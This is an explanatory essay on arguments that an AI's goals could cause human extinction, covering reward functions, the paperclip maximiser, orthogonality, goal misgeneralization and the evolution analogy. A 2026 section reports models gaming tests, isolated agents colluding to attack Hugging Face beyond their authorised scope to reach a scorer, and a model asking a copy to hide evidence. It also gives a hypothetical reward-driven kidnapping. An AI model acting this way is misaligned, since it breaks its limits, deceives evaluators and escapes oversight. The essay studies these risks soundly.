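# Could an AI's goals cause human extinction, and would the AI's own future be pointless?

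## The two claims and the ideas they rest on

Some researchers argue that an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could pursue a goal whose achievement would kill every human being. The AI would need a goal that leaves people out and enough power to rearrange the world to suit that goal, but it would not need to be cruel. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". A second claim, often made alongside the first, is that the AI would not be a worthy successor to humanity, because it would spend its existence on something worthless, or would neglect itself and die out too.

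The debate is more than twenty years old, but for most of that time few people outside the field followed it. That changed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic and formerly at OpenAI, published a resignation post. Millions of people then learned that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Senior scientists had been saying publicly for some time that AI could cause extinction. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, warned that companies racing for dominance could bring extinction closer by building machines with their own "preservation goals", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (2026).

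Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose an AI kills everyone and then builds a civilisation full of science, music and friendship. The first claim is true of that AI and the second is false. Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, describes a similar case in *Let's make paperclips!*. Arun retells the best-known story of an AI that uses up everything humans need, and suspects that the world it made "would be surprisingly rich". Now suppose a pandemic that no AI caused kills the last human, and the machines left behind keep filling warehouses until the power fails. Then the second claim is true and the first is false.

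### Reinforcement learning and the word "goal"

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries actions, and a training procedure adjusts it towards those that earn a higher numerical score, called the reward. The rule or program that computes the reward is called the reward function.

Take a robot vacuum cleaner in a flat with two rooms. The robot is the agent. Each morning it can do one of two things, clean the kitchen or clean the hall, and its reward is the number of grams of dust that land in its bin. For each room the program stores an estimate of the reward, which starts at zero. After every run it moves the estimate for that room a tenth of the way towards the reward that has just come in:

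new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

Suppose the kitchen always yields 5 grams and the hall 1 gram. One run in the kitchen raises the kitchen's estimate from 0 to 0.5, and a second raises it to 0.95, while one run in the hall raises the hall's estimate only to 0.1. The program usually picks the room with the higher estimate and occasionally tries the other. After a year the estimates are close to 5 and 1, and the robot spends nearly every morning in the kitchen. Large AI systems have a neural network with billions of adjustable values instead of two stored numbers, and the arithmetic is harder, but the loop is much the same.

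Much confusion in the extinction debate comes from failing to distinguish four parts of a story like this one: the designer's intention, the reward function, the robot's behaviour, and the goal the trained robot actually has. The designer wanted a clean flat. The reward function counts grams of dust in the bin, so a robot that could tip out its bin and suck up the same dust again would score very well. An observer sees the robot go to the kitchen. None of these settles what the robot's goal is. A robot that was after dust and one that was after kitchens would both go to the kitchen every morning. One could try to tell them apart by switching off the adjustments and moving all the dirt to the hall. This robot would keep driving to the kitchen, but it would be odd to conclude that it wants to be in kitchens, since it has only two numbers and a rule for comparing them.

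Names can hide this. *Danger of suggestive terminology* repeats an old complaint about programmers who label a piece of code "goal" or "understand" and then treat the label as evidence of what the code does. The vacuum's designer could have named the first number "desire for a clean kitchen" without changing the robot's behaviour. The word "reward" can mislead in a similar way. In the example, the reward changed the stored numbers, but nothing in the procedure copied the reward function into the robot as a thing to want. A more capable system might come to want its reward, what its designer intended, or something else that happened to go along with both during training. The fact that an AI was trained to maximise X therefore doesn't by itself show that it wants X.

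A system is goal-directed to the extent that it chooses actions because it expects them to bring about some outcome. If the kitchen door is shut, a robot vacuum bumps against it. A more goal-directed machine would look for another way in, and a much more goal-directed one would have foreseen the problem and wedged the door open the night before. For that machine, the open door is an instrumental goal, which it pursues because it helps with something else. Collecting dust may be a final goal, which it pursues for its own sake.

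The far end of the scale is the expected-utility maximiser. This is an agent with a utility function U, which assigns a number to every possible outcome o. For each action a that is open to it, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

An agent that maximises expected value multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, people who studied AI risk in the 2000s adopted AI research's common practice of modelling systems as rational agents of this kind. They found many of the problems they still work on by asking what such an agent would do in the real world.

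The standard example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author and one of the first people to write about AI and extinction at length. *Paperclip maximizer* defines an agent whose utility increases linearly with the number of paperclips, multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. Given a choice between a thousand clips for certain and a one-in-a-hundred chance of a million equally durable clips, the agent gambles, because the gamble is worth 10,000 clips on average. It never has enough clips, since the millionth counts for as much as the first. Yudkowsky doesn't require the agent to calculate perfectly, only to prefer, whenever it has weighed two actions, the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

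Nobody has built such a maximiser. How closely real systems resemble one matters a good deal, because a result that holds for a maximiser may not hold for a machine that is only somewhat goal-directed.

### The paperclip maximiser

Machines that destroy or control humanity appeared in fiction long before the paperclip thought experiment. Muehlhauser (2012) lists two examples in a timeline of the subject. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), robots kill every human but one. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines are directed to serve people and guard them from harm, and they do this so thoroughly that they interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists.

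The philosophical version grew out of a disagreement about whether great intelligence makes a being moral. In December 1998 Yudkowsky thought we could rely on superintelligent beings to recognize the objectively moral thing to do, if there was one, and to do it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted this in an exchange preserved in a message by Yudkowsky (1998). Bostrom wrote that very intelligent humans can be very wicked, and that he did not see why wickedness should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. Yudkowsky later adopted a view much like Bostrom's and became its best-known advocate.

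Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. He thought it perfectly possible for a superintelligence to have a completely arbitrary sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and to resist any attempt to change that goal. He reasoned that if your top goal is X, changing yourself to want Y instead would make X less likely, so your current goal gives you a reason not to change. Such a goal could arise, he wrote, if a well-meaning team of programmers made a big mistake in designing the goal system. The superintelligence would then turn first the earth and later growing portions of space into paperclip factories. He nevertheless ended the paper by recommending that superintelligence be built, with great care,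 as soon as possible.

Bostrom (2012) returned to the example in *The Superintelligent Will*, listing paperclips alongside counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi. He added that an AI with a goal like these would be easier to build than one with human-like values. The same paper names the two ideas the story mainly depends on. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental ones, such as survival and resources. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the example to a general audience, and Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* traces the computer game *Universal Paperclips* back to it.

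Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip maximiser would harm people because their bodies contain atoms it could use for paperclips, not because it hated them. Every person it left alive would mean fewer paperclips. The argument appears in a list of premises to which the economist Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib (2016). Caplan granted that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found several of the neighbouring premises too full of jargon to judge.

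A paperclip maximiser would have no reason to switch to a better way of holding documents together, because paperclips are its final goal, wanted for their own sake. People often feel that such a clever machine would see that its project was silly, and Keith Henson raised a similar objection on a mailing list in 2004. He suggested that a machine that began to think about what paperclips are for might switch to plastic clips, then to report covers, which do a better job, and might end up making magnetic media. Yudkowsky (2004) replied by asking why any of that would matter to a mind that only wants paperclips. Henson had imagined an agent for which paperclips are an instrumental goal, as they are for us, and that agent would drop them when it found something that held documents together better.

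The story now circulates in two versions, which support different arguments. In one, somebody asks for paperclips and the machine takes the instruction literally. *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment* gives a typical example, in which John asks an AI called Mary for as many paperclips as she can get, and she starts by draining his bank account, trading Bitcoin and opening factories. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter about Bostrom's life, likewise describes a system whose task is to improve the output of a paperclip factory. In the other version, nobody asks for paperclips. The designers aim for a sensible goal, but training happens to leave the AI with a different one, which looks random to a human observer. The "paperclips" are then tiny molecular shapes that happen to satisfy this goal with the fewest resources. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki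 entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, uses the word "squiggle" so that readers don't think of office supplies. Researchers call the first failure outer misalignment, meaning that the designers specify the wrong goal, and the second inner misalignment, meaning that the system ends up with a goal other than the one they specified.

Sources disagree about who came up with the paperclip example and which failure it was meant to illustrate. Yudkowsky has since said that he intended the inner lesson, and LessWrong's entry traces the idea to a message of his on the Extropians mailing list. An earlier version of the entry credited conversations between him and Bostrom around 2003, as the revision history on Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer* shows. In *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, the journalist Angela Chen (2014) credited Bostrom alone and wrote that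 he devised the experiment to expose our habit of picturing superintelligent machines as clever maths nerds. Yudkowsky's earliest known message mentioning paperclips dates from March 2003, a few months before Bostrom presented his paper at a conference, but Bostrom must have written the paper some time before that, so the dates are weak evidence of who had the idea first. Bostrom's 2003 wording is closer to the outer failure, since he blames the design of the goal system, but his text doesn't mention a factory owner or an order for paperclips, which later retellings seem to have added.

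The difference matters because the two versions need different defenses. If the danger is literal obedience, a natural reply is that a superintelligent Mary would know what John meant, and the debate turns to whether she would care. If the danger comes from the goals that training produces, John's wording is irrelevant, because his request never became the AI's goal. Advocates of this second version must instead show that training produces goals far from the intended ones.

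### Extinction, takeover and what comes after

Human extinction means the death of every human being. Takeover means that AI systems gain control which humans cannot reverse. Williamson's machines take over without killing off the species, and Čapek's robots leave one human alive, so they have not yet caused extinction. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a superintelligence could kill all other agents, but that it could also persuade them to change their behaviour or block their attempts to interfere. Extinction could also happen without takeover, for example if a human group used an AI to design a pathogen that killed everyone.

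Most people who expect extinction expect humans to lose control of AI first, though this need not be sudden. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), a researcher describes a fast route, in which a rogue AI disempowers humanity, and a gradual one. The researcher thinks extinction by one of these routes is probably more likely than not.

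The term "existential disaster" covers more than human extinction. Bostrom (2009) defines it as any event that causes the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. An AI built on Earth is itself Earth-originating intelligent life, so if it killed every human and carried on, such life would not have gone extinct. The event would then meet Bostrom's definition only if the AI's future fell drastically short of what might have been, which is roughly the second claim.

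The second claim can also be read in two ways. When people say that an AI that destroyed us would follow us to extinction, they sometimes mean it literally, but they may mean that the AI would survive and do nothing of value. The usual example of the latter is the paperclip maximiser. LessWrong concedes that the maximiser's behaviour looks like "super-stupidity", and explains that it would be stupid for humans because it sacrifices life, love and variety, but that none of these is part of the machine's goal. Bostrom's 2003 paper describes a less obvious case, in which a superintelligence might create a state of affairs that we would now call desirable but that turned out to be a false utopia, permanently lacking something essential to human flourishing.

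On the other reading, the AI literally ceases to exist. It might fail to maintain the power stations it runs on, or it might tamper with its reward to secure the highest possible value and then pursue nothing else for its own sake, which is known as wireheading. The paperclip maximiser is a poor example here because it has a strong reason to keep itself working. Bostrom argues that an agent whose final goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has an instrumental reason to survive even if it places no value on its own survival. An agent has no such reason once its goal is complete. Bostrom also points out that software can copy itself and change bodies, so losing one particular machine may not matter much. An AI successor, meaning an AI or population of AIs that continues after humanity and shapes the future in its place, would die out only if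 no copy or descendant was left running.

The argument as a whole therefore has to answer five questions.

1. Can an AI have a goal whose pursuit would kill everyone, and would its training give it one?
2. Would an AI with such a goal seek power over people?
3. If it got that power, would it kill everyone?
4. Would it then last?
5. If it lasted, would its future be worth anything?

The usual argument for the first claim requires a yes to each of the first three questions. Few people deny that such an AI is conceivable, so they mainly disagree about how likely each yes is. The second claim requires a no to either the fourth or the fifth question.

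## How an AI could come to have a goal that kills people

An AI could end up with a goal that kills people in at least three ways. Somebody could give it such a goal on purpose. It could also get one without anyone wanting the harm, either through outer misalignment, where the designers specify the wrong goal, or through inner misalignment, where training produces a different goal from the one they specified.

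### Deliberate goals

In April 2023 a user of Auto-GPT gave the program a list of goals that included "destroy humanity", "establish global dominance" and "attain immortality". Auto-GPT was a new open-source program that let a language model write its own next instructions, so it could work through a project without a person typing every step. This version was called ChaosGPT and ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. It tried to research nuclear weapons and recruit other AI agents, and it posted messages meant to influence people. By the time Vice published *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, the only result was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

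ChaosGPT did what its user asked. OpenAI would presumably have preferred a refusal, but the destructive goal did not come from a badly written reward function or from the model confusing one goal with another. It existed only as text in the program's instructions and could have been deleted. For a case like this to end in extinction, someone would have to want everyone dead and obtain a system capable of killing them. The system would also have to comply, or the person would have to get around the training that made it refuse. Making AIs more obedient would not prevent this, and may make it more likely.

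The poor result in 2023 is weak evidence of what a later system could do with the same instructions. GPT-3.5 was limited by the standards of 2026, when AI agents broke into a real company that nobody had told them to attack. But few people want everyone dead, and most of the debate about extinction concerns AIs that nobody asked to hurt anyone.

### Misspecified rewards

A designer may want a helpful assistant or a fair referee, but a reward function is code and must refer to something a computer can measure. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system scores well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend.

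In one well-known case, a graduate student wanted a program that was good at a version of tic-tac-toe in which players need five in a row on an infinitely large board. The student used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies a population of programs and keeps the ones that score best, and scored the programs by their wins. The algorithm produced a player that won by default, without playing well, because it requested moves extremely far from the centre and the opposing program crashed.

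This is harmless in a board game, because the program can't affect anything outside the game and the programmer can patch the loophole. The worry is about agents that use RL or search to carry out plans in the real world. Search here means using a model of the world to predict where different plans would lead, then picking the plan with the best predicted score. Companies want such agents because they might find plans that no human would think of, but the same ability lets them find loopholes.

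Take an imaginary office assistant that earns one point each time its supervisor presses a button marked "approve". If the assistant does good work, the supervisor presses the button 40 times a day. The assistant could instead kidnap the supervisor's children and demand a press every second for eight hours a day, which comes to 28,800 presses. Suppose the kidnapping works with probability p, and that if it fails the assistant gets nothing. An assistant that maximises its expected number of presses will prefer the kidnapping when

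28,800 × p > 40, that is, when p > 1/720

The threshold is the same over a whole year, even if the supervisor permanently switches the assistant off after a failed attempt, because a year multiplies both sides of the comparison by the same number of days. An assistant with a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding at the kidnapping does good work, and its supervisor concludes that the reward function is fine. With the same reward function, an assistant with a one-in-a-hundred chance starts planning the kidnapping, so years of good behaviour from weaker assistants would not have revealed the problem.

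The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes an agent that wants button presses and looks far enough ahead to plan for them. RL does not guarantee either, as the robot vacuum showed. People who make the argument accept this but think it makes the children only a little safer. The assistant could want presses, praise, or a mix of presses, praise and smiles, and it could pursue them clumsily, but the children would still be in danger unless it also cared about them. On this view, the problem is that the assistant doesn't care about people, and nobody knows how to write a reward function that reliably makes it care.

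An AI clever enough to organise a kidnapping would probably also know that the supervisor never wanted one. But nothing in the basic RL procedure makes that knowledge affect what the AI is trying to do. The robot vacuum's update rule had no term for the designer's wishes, which could influence the robot only through the reward. The same is true of the more complicated rules that larger systems use.

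An AI could understand what its designers intended and still not share that goal. Suppose aliens landed, proved that they had designed our species, and explained that they had accidentally left out the urge to eat our children. We could understand their intention perfectly and still fight them off when they came to correct the mistake. This argument is most persuasive for a system that receives only a numerical score from its designers, and less so for one that takes instructions in ordinary language and has had a lot of practice following them.

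Designers could try to write a better reward function. Some proposals name something good, such as cooperation or human flourishing, without explaining how a computer would measure it, so they can't yet be tested. Others use a second AI, trained on examples of good behaviour, to do the measuring. Nobody then has to write the definition by hand, but the second AI has blind spots, and an agent that searches hard for high scores will tend to find them. When researchers searched for images that got the highest possible output from a trained image classifier, they got strange patterns that don't look like ordinary photographs. Similarly, a resourceful person who spent several years trying to get high marks from an AI judge would probably learn which phrases fool it.

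Designers can penalise an agent for straying too far from familiar behaviour. This reduces the risk, but it also rules out many of the novel solutions that made reinforcement learning attractive, so designers will face pressure to relax the penalty.

### Mislearned goals

Even a correct reward function may not give an AI the intended goal. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on it for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They wanted the agent to get the coin, so they gave it 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

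The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still played well in most respects, but it missed the coin and headed for the right-hand end of the level. During training, "get the coin" and "get to the end" had earned the same reward on every level, so rewards from longer training could not have favored one goal over the other. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in new situations.

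More varied training helps. Di Langosco and colleagues found that the more often they placed the coin at random during training, the less often the agent went wrong. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that training with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a different remedy, an algorithm called ACE (for "concept extrapolation"). The ACE agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then continued training on levels with the coin elsewhere, without any information about reward, and learned to go for the coin.

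These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew which feature to vary, and the coin was easy to move. For a powerful AI, the corresponding feature might be whether humans can still stop it, and developers can't repeatedly give an AI real control of the world to test how it behaves. An AI that never harms people could behave identically throughout training to one that refrains only while people can switch it off. Neither would be penalized for killing, since an AI that killed everyone would leave nobody to penalize it. Developers can stage situations in which humans seem unable to stop the AI, but this only works if the AI can't tell that they are fake.

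There is also some reason to expect training to produce particular wrong goals rather than random ones. For example, developers might reward an AI each time its supervisor smiles, hoping it will come to care whether the supervisor is happy. Training may be more likely to make the AI want smiles, because a smile is easier to recognise than happiness and comes immediately before the reward every time, while a happy supervisor sometimes keeps a straight face. The AI might behave kindly at first by chance, and the reward might reinforce that behaviour without making kindness the AI's goal.

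The CoinRun agent arguably doesn't have a goal at all. It may have little more than a learned tendency to run right and jump over things, much as the robot vacuum tended to drive to the kitchen. Such an agent is far from planning to kill anyone, so those who expect extinction must also argue that more capable systems will be more goal-directed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued this case, claims in *The Problem* (2024) that a superintelligent AI is very likely to behave in a goal-oriented way and to pursue the wrong goals.

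Yudkowsky and Soares support the first part by arguing that systems that try to achieve things do better on many tasks, so training will favour them. Companies also want AIs that can complete long projects, and if one training method fails to produce them, companies will probably look for another that does. I find the argument for the second part less direct, and it relies heavily on an analogy with human evolution.

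### The analogy with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares think that AIs will end up caring about things other than what they were trained for, much as humans did under natural selection. Selection favoured those of our ancestors who left the most descendants, yet few people try to leave as many as possible, and people invented contraception. Sugar was a good source of energy, so people evolved to enjoy sweet food, and then they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost no energy. An engineer who knew only what selection favoured would have been unlikely to predict sucralose, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's goals to be just as hard to predict from what it was trained for.

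*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critical essay, sets out the reasoning in three steps: evolution is analogous to a loss function (a score that training is designed to lower), humans do not want to minimise that loss, and therefore AIs will not want to minimise the loss on which their developers train them. The essay objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals for humans to betray, but it concedes that the argument does not need such goals, since a loss function has none either.

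A more damaging reply is that developers supervise training closely, while nobody supervised human evolution. They choose the data, test the system along the way, and can stop and retrain it when they dislike what they see. Evolution also acted only indirectly on the brain. It selected genes, which shape a brain that then does most of its learning within one lifetime, and most of that learning was lost when the person died. AI developers put most of their computing power into directly training one large network, which is the network that will make the decisions. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* uses this difference to argue against a separate prediction, that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead as human abilities did, but the difference also weakens the analogy about goals.

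Some people drop the evolution analogy but keep its conclusion, comparing AI training with a human childhood instead. In this comparison, a designer gives early humans a powerful ability to learn and a set of innate pleasures and pains, hoping that they will grow up wanting many descendants. Even if the designer chooses the pleasures with great care, the adults might want sweets and company instead. Others point out that recent models reason at length before answering a problem, which looks a little more like learning within a lifetime. Supervision is also limited because an agent's behaviour can fit more than one goal, as collecting coins does in the CoinRun case.

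The analogy with human evolution shows that a process that selects for one thing can produce minds that want other things. But it is a single case, and a poor guide to how far an AI's goals will differ from what its training selects for. Natural selection's "failure" with humans has been mild so far, since most people still want children or love the ones they have, and there are eight billion of us. Whether it stays mild depends on what humans do with their genes in future. The argument for extinction requires a difference so large that the AI's goals leave no room for living people.

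### Cheating and break-ins in 2026

Large commercial models now game their tests, as game-playing agents have done in experiments. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks in June. It counted the model as cheating if it exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model that METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

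The cheating was common enough to wreck the measurement. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that the model completes half the time. The answer depended on what METR did with the cheating attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
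| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Its tests also focused on what the model could do rather than on what it was trying to do. The results show that a widely used model will sometimes get a high score using methods its testers have forbidden, but they don't show why. The model might have learned to value passing tests, or it might have picked up habits that were rewarded in training without valuing anything in particular.

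A far more serious incident followed in July. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises that require an agent to retrieve a piece of data by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. Some of the exercises were impossible by mistake. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an unreleased internal model. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes an inquiry that METR and the safety group Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI's offices, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent.

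The full report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is unusually informative about motives because the investigators could read the reasoning the agents wrote before acting. They looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, each of which could have several reasons. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer, the program that would mark their work, or access to it. Another reason, given by 89, was to find task solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for around 60 percent, and finding solutions or records for roughly 30 percent. None of the listed motives was a wish to damage Hugging Face.

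These figures are rough because an AI model did the classifying and the investigators had no time to check it in detail, but the general picture is clear enough. The agents had already worked out the answers to their exercises by illegitimate means, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they had.

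Wanting a high score explains much of what each agent did, but not all of it. Wijk and colleagues also describe agents that put their own tasks at risk so that others could learn how the scorer worked. One agent observed that it would not be around to see the result and called the experiment altruistic. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do this. Perhaps these agents had adopted the whole group's success as a goal, or were repeating patterns of teamwork found in human writing.

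It isn't clear from the incident whether the fault lay in the reward or in what the agents learned from it. Earlier training may have rewarded passing marks however the agents got them, which would mean the reward was misspecified. Or the agents may have learned to pursue any sort of success even though training rewarded only honest success, which would mean the goal was mislearned. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had called for investigators to look for particular training runs that reinforced the misbehaviour. The August inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

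*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which one of the investigators wrote in a personal capacity, calls the attack a major warning shot. A comment on the post offers a plainer reading, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found it useful to hide information and influence the evaluator. Both views can be true. Nobody died, and wanting to pass a test is very different from wanting to harm anyone. But the usual argument for extinction doesn't require an agent that wants to harm people, only one that will do serious damage in pursuit of another goal. These agents did some damage to get a mark in an exercise, and nobody tested how much more they would have been willing to do.

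### Models that already understand people

Doubters have a good reason to think that language models are less alien than the agents in the older arguments. Developers first train these models to predict enormous quantities of human writing, and a model can't do that well without learning a great deal about what people mean. They then train it to be useful to the people who talk to it. Someone who asks a current chatbot for as many paperclips as possible is likely to get a list of suppliers. The doubters see no obvious reason why a system that has absorbed so many human goals, with all their unstated limits, should end up with a simple goal that ignores those limits. (How far arguments about RL apply to language models at all is a dispute of its own.)

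They also point out that the known failures tend to resemble the intended behaviour. In one famous case, an AI that was supposed to finish a virtual boat race went round in circles hitting targets, which was still recognisably a bad way of playing a boat-racing game. Concluding from failures like this that an AI could kill everyone is a large step, and it needs more support than examples of misbehaviour.

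People who believe in the danger answer that two goals can overlap a great deal and still lead to very different results when a powerful agent pursues them. They also deny that learning to predict people makes a system share people's aims. Human brains constantly predict what a person will see and hear next, and this may be one of the strongest signals they learn from, but hardly anyone's main goal in life is to predict sights and sounds correctly.

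The Hugging Face transcripts contain evidence for both sides of this disagreement. The agents often understood the limits of their task very well, so the trouble was not that they misunderstood what people meant. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server, and another admitted that the attack was outside the intended scope before reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But some human scruples did have an effect. One agent refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Another asked the group whether it could email a researcher for access to some data, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get past security. Wijk and colleagues found that such concerns only rarely changed what the agents did. They found between three and six agents that considered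 alerting a human, and none that did.

If later models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection, so it warns against quickly treating better behaviour as evidence for the doubters. It took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But the model already reasoned about METR's test environment, and in incidents that OpenAI disclosed, it tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR thinks that outside testers can't use ordinary tests before release to rule out that a model has learned to avoid detection, and that they would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

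## Whether most goals would make a powerful AI dangerous

Outside testers may be unable to tell what goal a trained model has. According to the best-known argument for extinction, that hardly matters, because almost any goal would give a sufficiently capable AI reasons to seek power over people. The argument has three premises:

1. Intelligence does not fix goals, so a very capable AI could have almost any final goal.
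2. Most final goals are easier to achieve for an agent that survives, controls resources and stops others from changing its goals.
3. An agent far more capable than humans that pursues survival, resources and resistance to change will come into conflict with them.

The third premise stops at conflict, which humans might survive.

### Whether intelligence brings good goals with it

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, a mind could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach an end. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system wouldn't have enough memory to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

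The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds could exist and doesn't establish which ones developers are likely to build. According to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, people defend this modest claim and then argue as though they had established a stronger one, that hostile AI is likely. That criticism is fair when someone infers extinction directly from orthogonality. In the argument above, the thesis shows only that we can't assume an AI clever enough to be dangerous would also be too wise to do harm.

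Bostrom doesn't have to deny that there are moral truths. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom answers that the man could still be an excellent planner, and excellent planning is what would make an AI powerful. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that the man could plan so well, and borrows a version of the case from the philosopher Sharon Street, in which a woman called Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Her preference makes her a worse planner. A paperclip maximiser doesn't have this problem, because its goal stays the same from day to day.

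Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the word "intelligence" changes meaning partway through the argument. An AI would escape human control only if it were generally intelligent, meaning better than us at nearly everything that matters. The orthogonality thesis uses a narrower sense, skill at achieving whatever goals one has. Ethical reasoning is one of the things that matter, so a generally intelligent AI would be good at it and could ask whether its own goal was worth having. Their example is a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go. People who fear AI readily imagine this machine realising that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary that these people never imagine it realising that killing all humans is bad or that promises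 are worth keeping.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) replies that the machine can have all of these thoughts without accepting them all. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", killing everyone isn't bad so long as the number of wins stays the same, and a clever machine will see that. If "bad" means "breaks the Ten Commandments" or "adds to the suffering in the world", the machine can agree that the killing would be bad and still have no reason to care. It also won't easily trade its goal for a better one because, as Bostrom argued in 2003, it would judge the change by its current goal.

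Häggström describes a case in which a maximiser would change its goal. A more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip in reach if it refuses, and promises to build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it obeys. The maximiser rewrites its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

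He also admits that his reply would fail if three contested philosophical claims were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Even then, people might not be safe, because if the true morality required as much pleasure as possible, a perfectly moral AI might turn our bodies into something that produces more pleasure per kilogram. Häggström is sceptical of the three claims taken together. Plenty of people can follow an ethical argument and ignore it, which gives some support to his scepticism about the third.

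Petersen's main argument starts from the vagueness of goals. An AI told to maximise paperclips would have to know whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that snap on first use. Its programmers couldn't answer every such question in advance, so the AI would have to work out part of its goal itself. It couldn't test the possible answers against its final goal, because it would still be working out what that goal is. Petersen thinks it would look for the answers that fit best with one another and with everything else it believes, much as people do when they try to discover what they really want.

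Petersen then argues that this search would lead the AI to consider other people. Software can copy itself, so the AI would see its later copies as continuing its own project. By the same reasoning, it should see itself as continuing its designers' project. They wanted paperclips to clip paper, and the clips couldn't serve that purpose if the AI turned all the paper and people into clips. The designers took their own aims partly from others, so the AI would come to weigh everybody's goals against each other, which he considers close to ethical reasoning.

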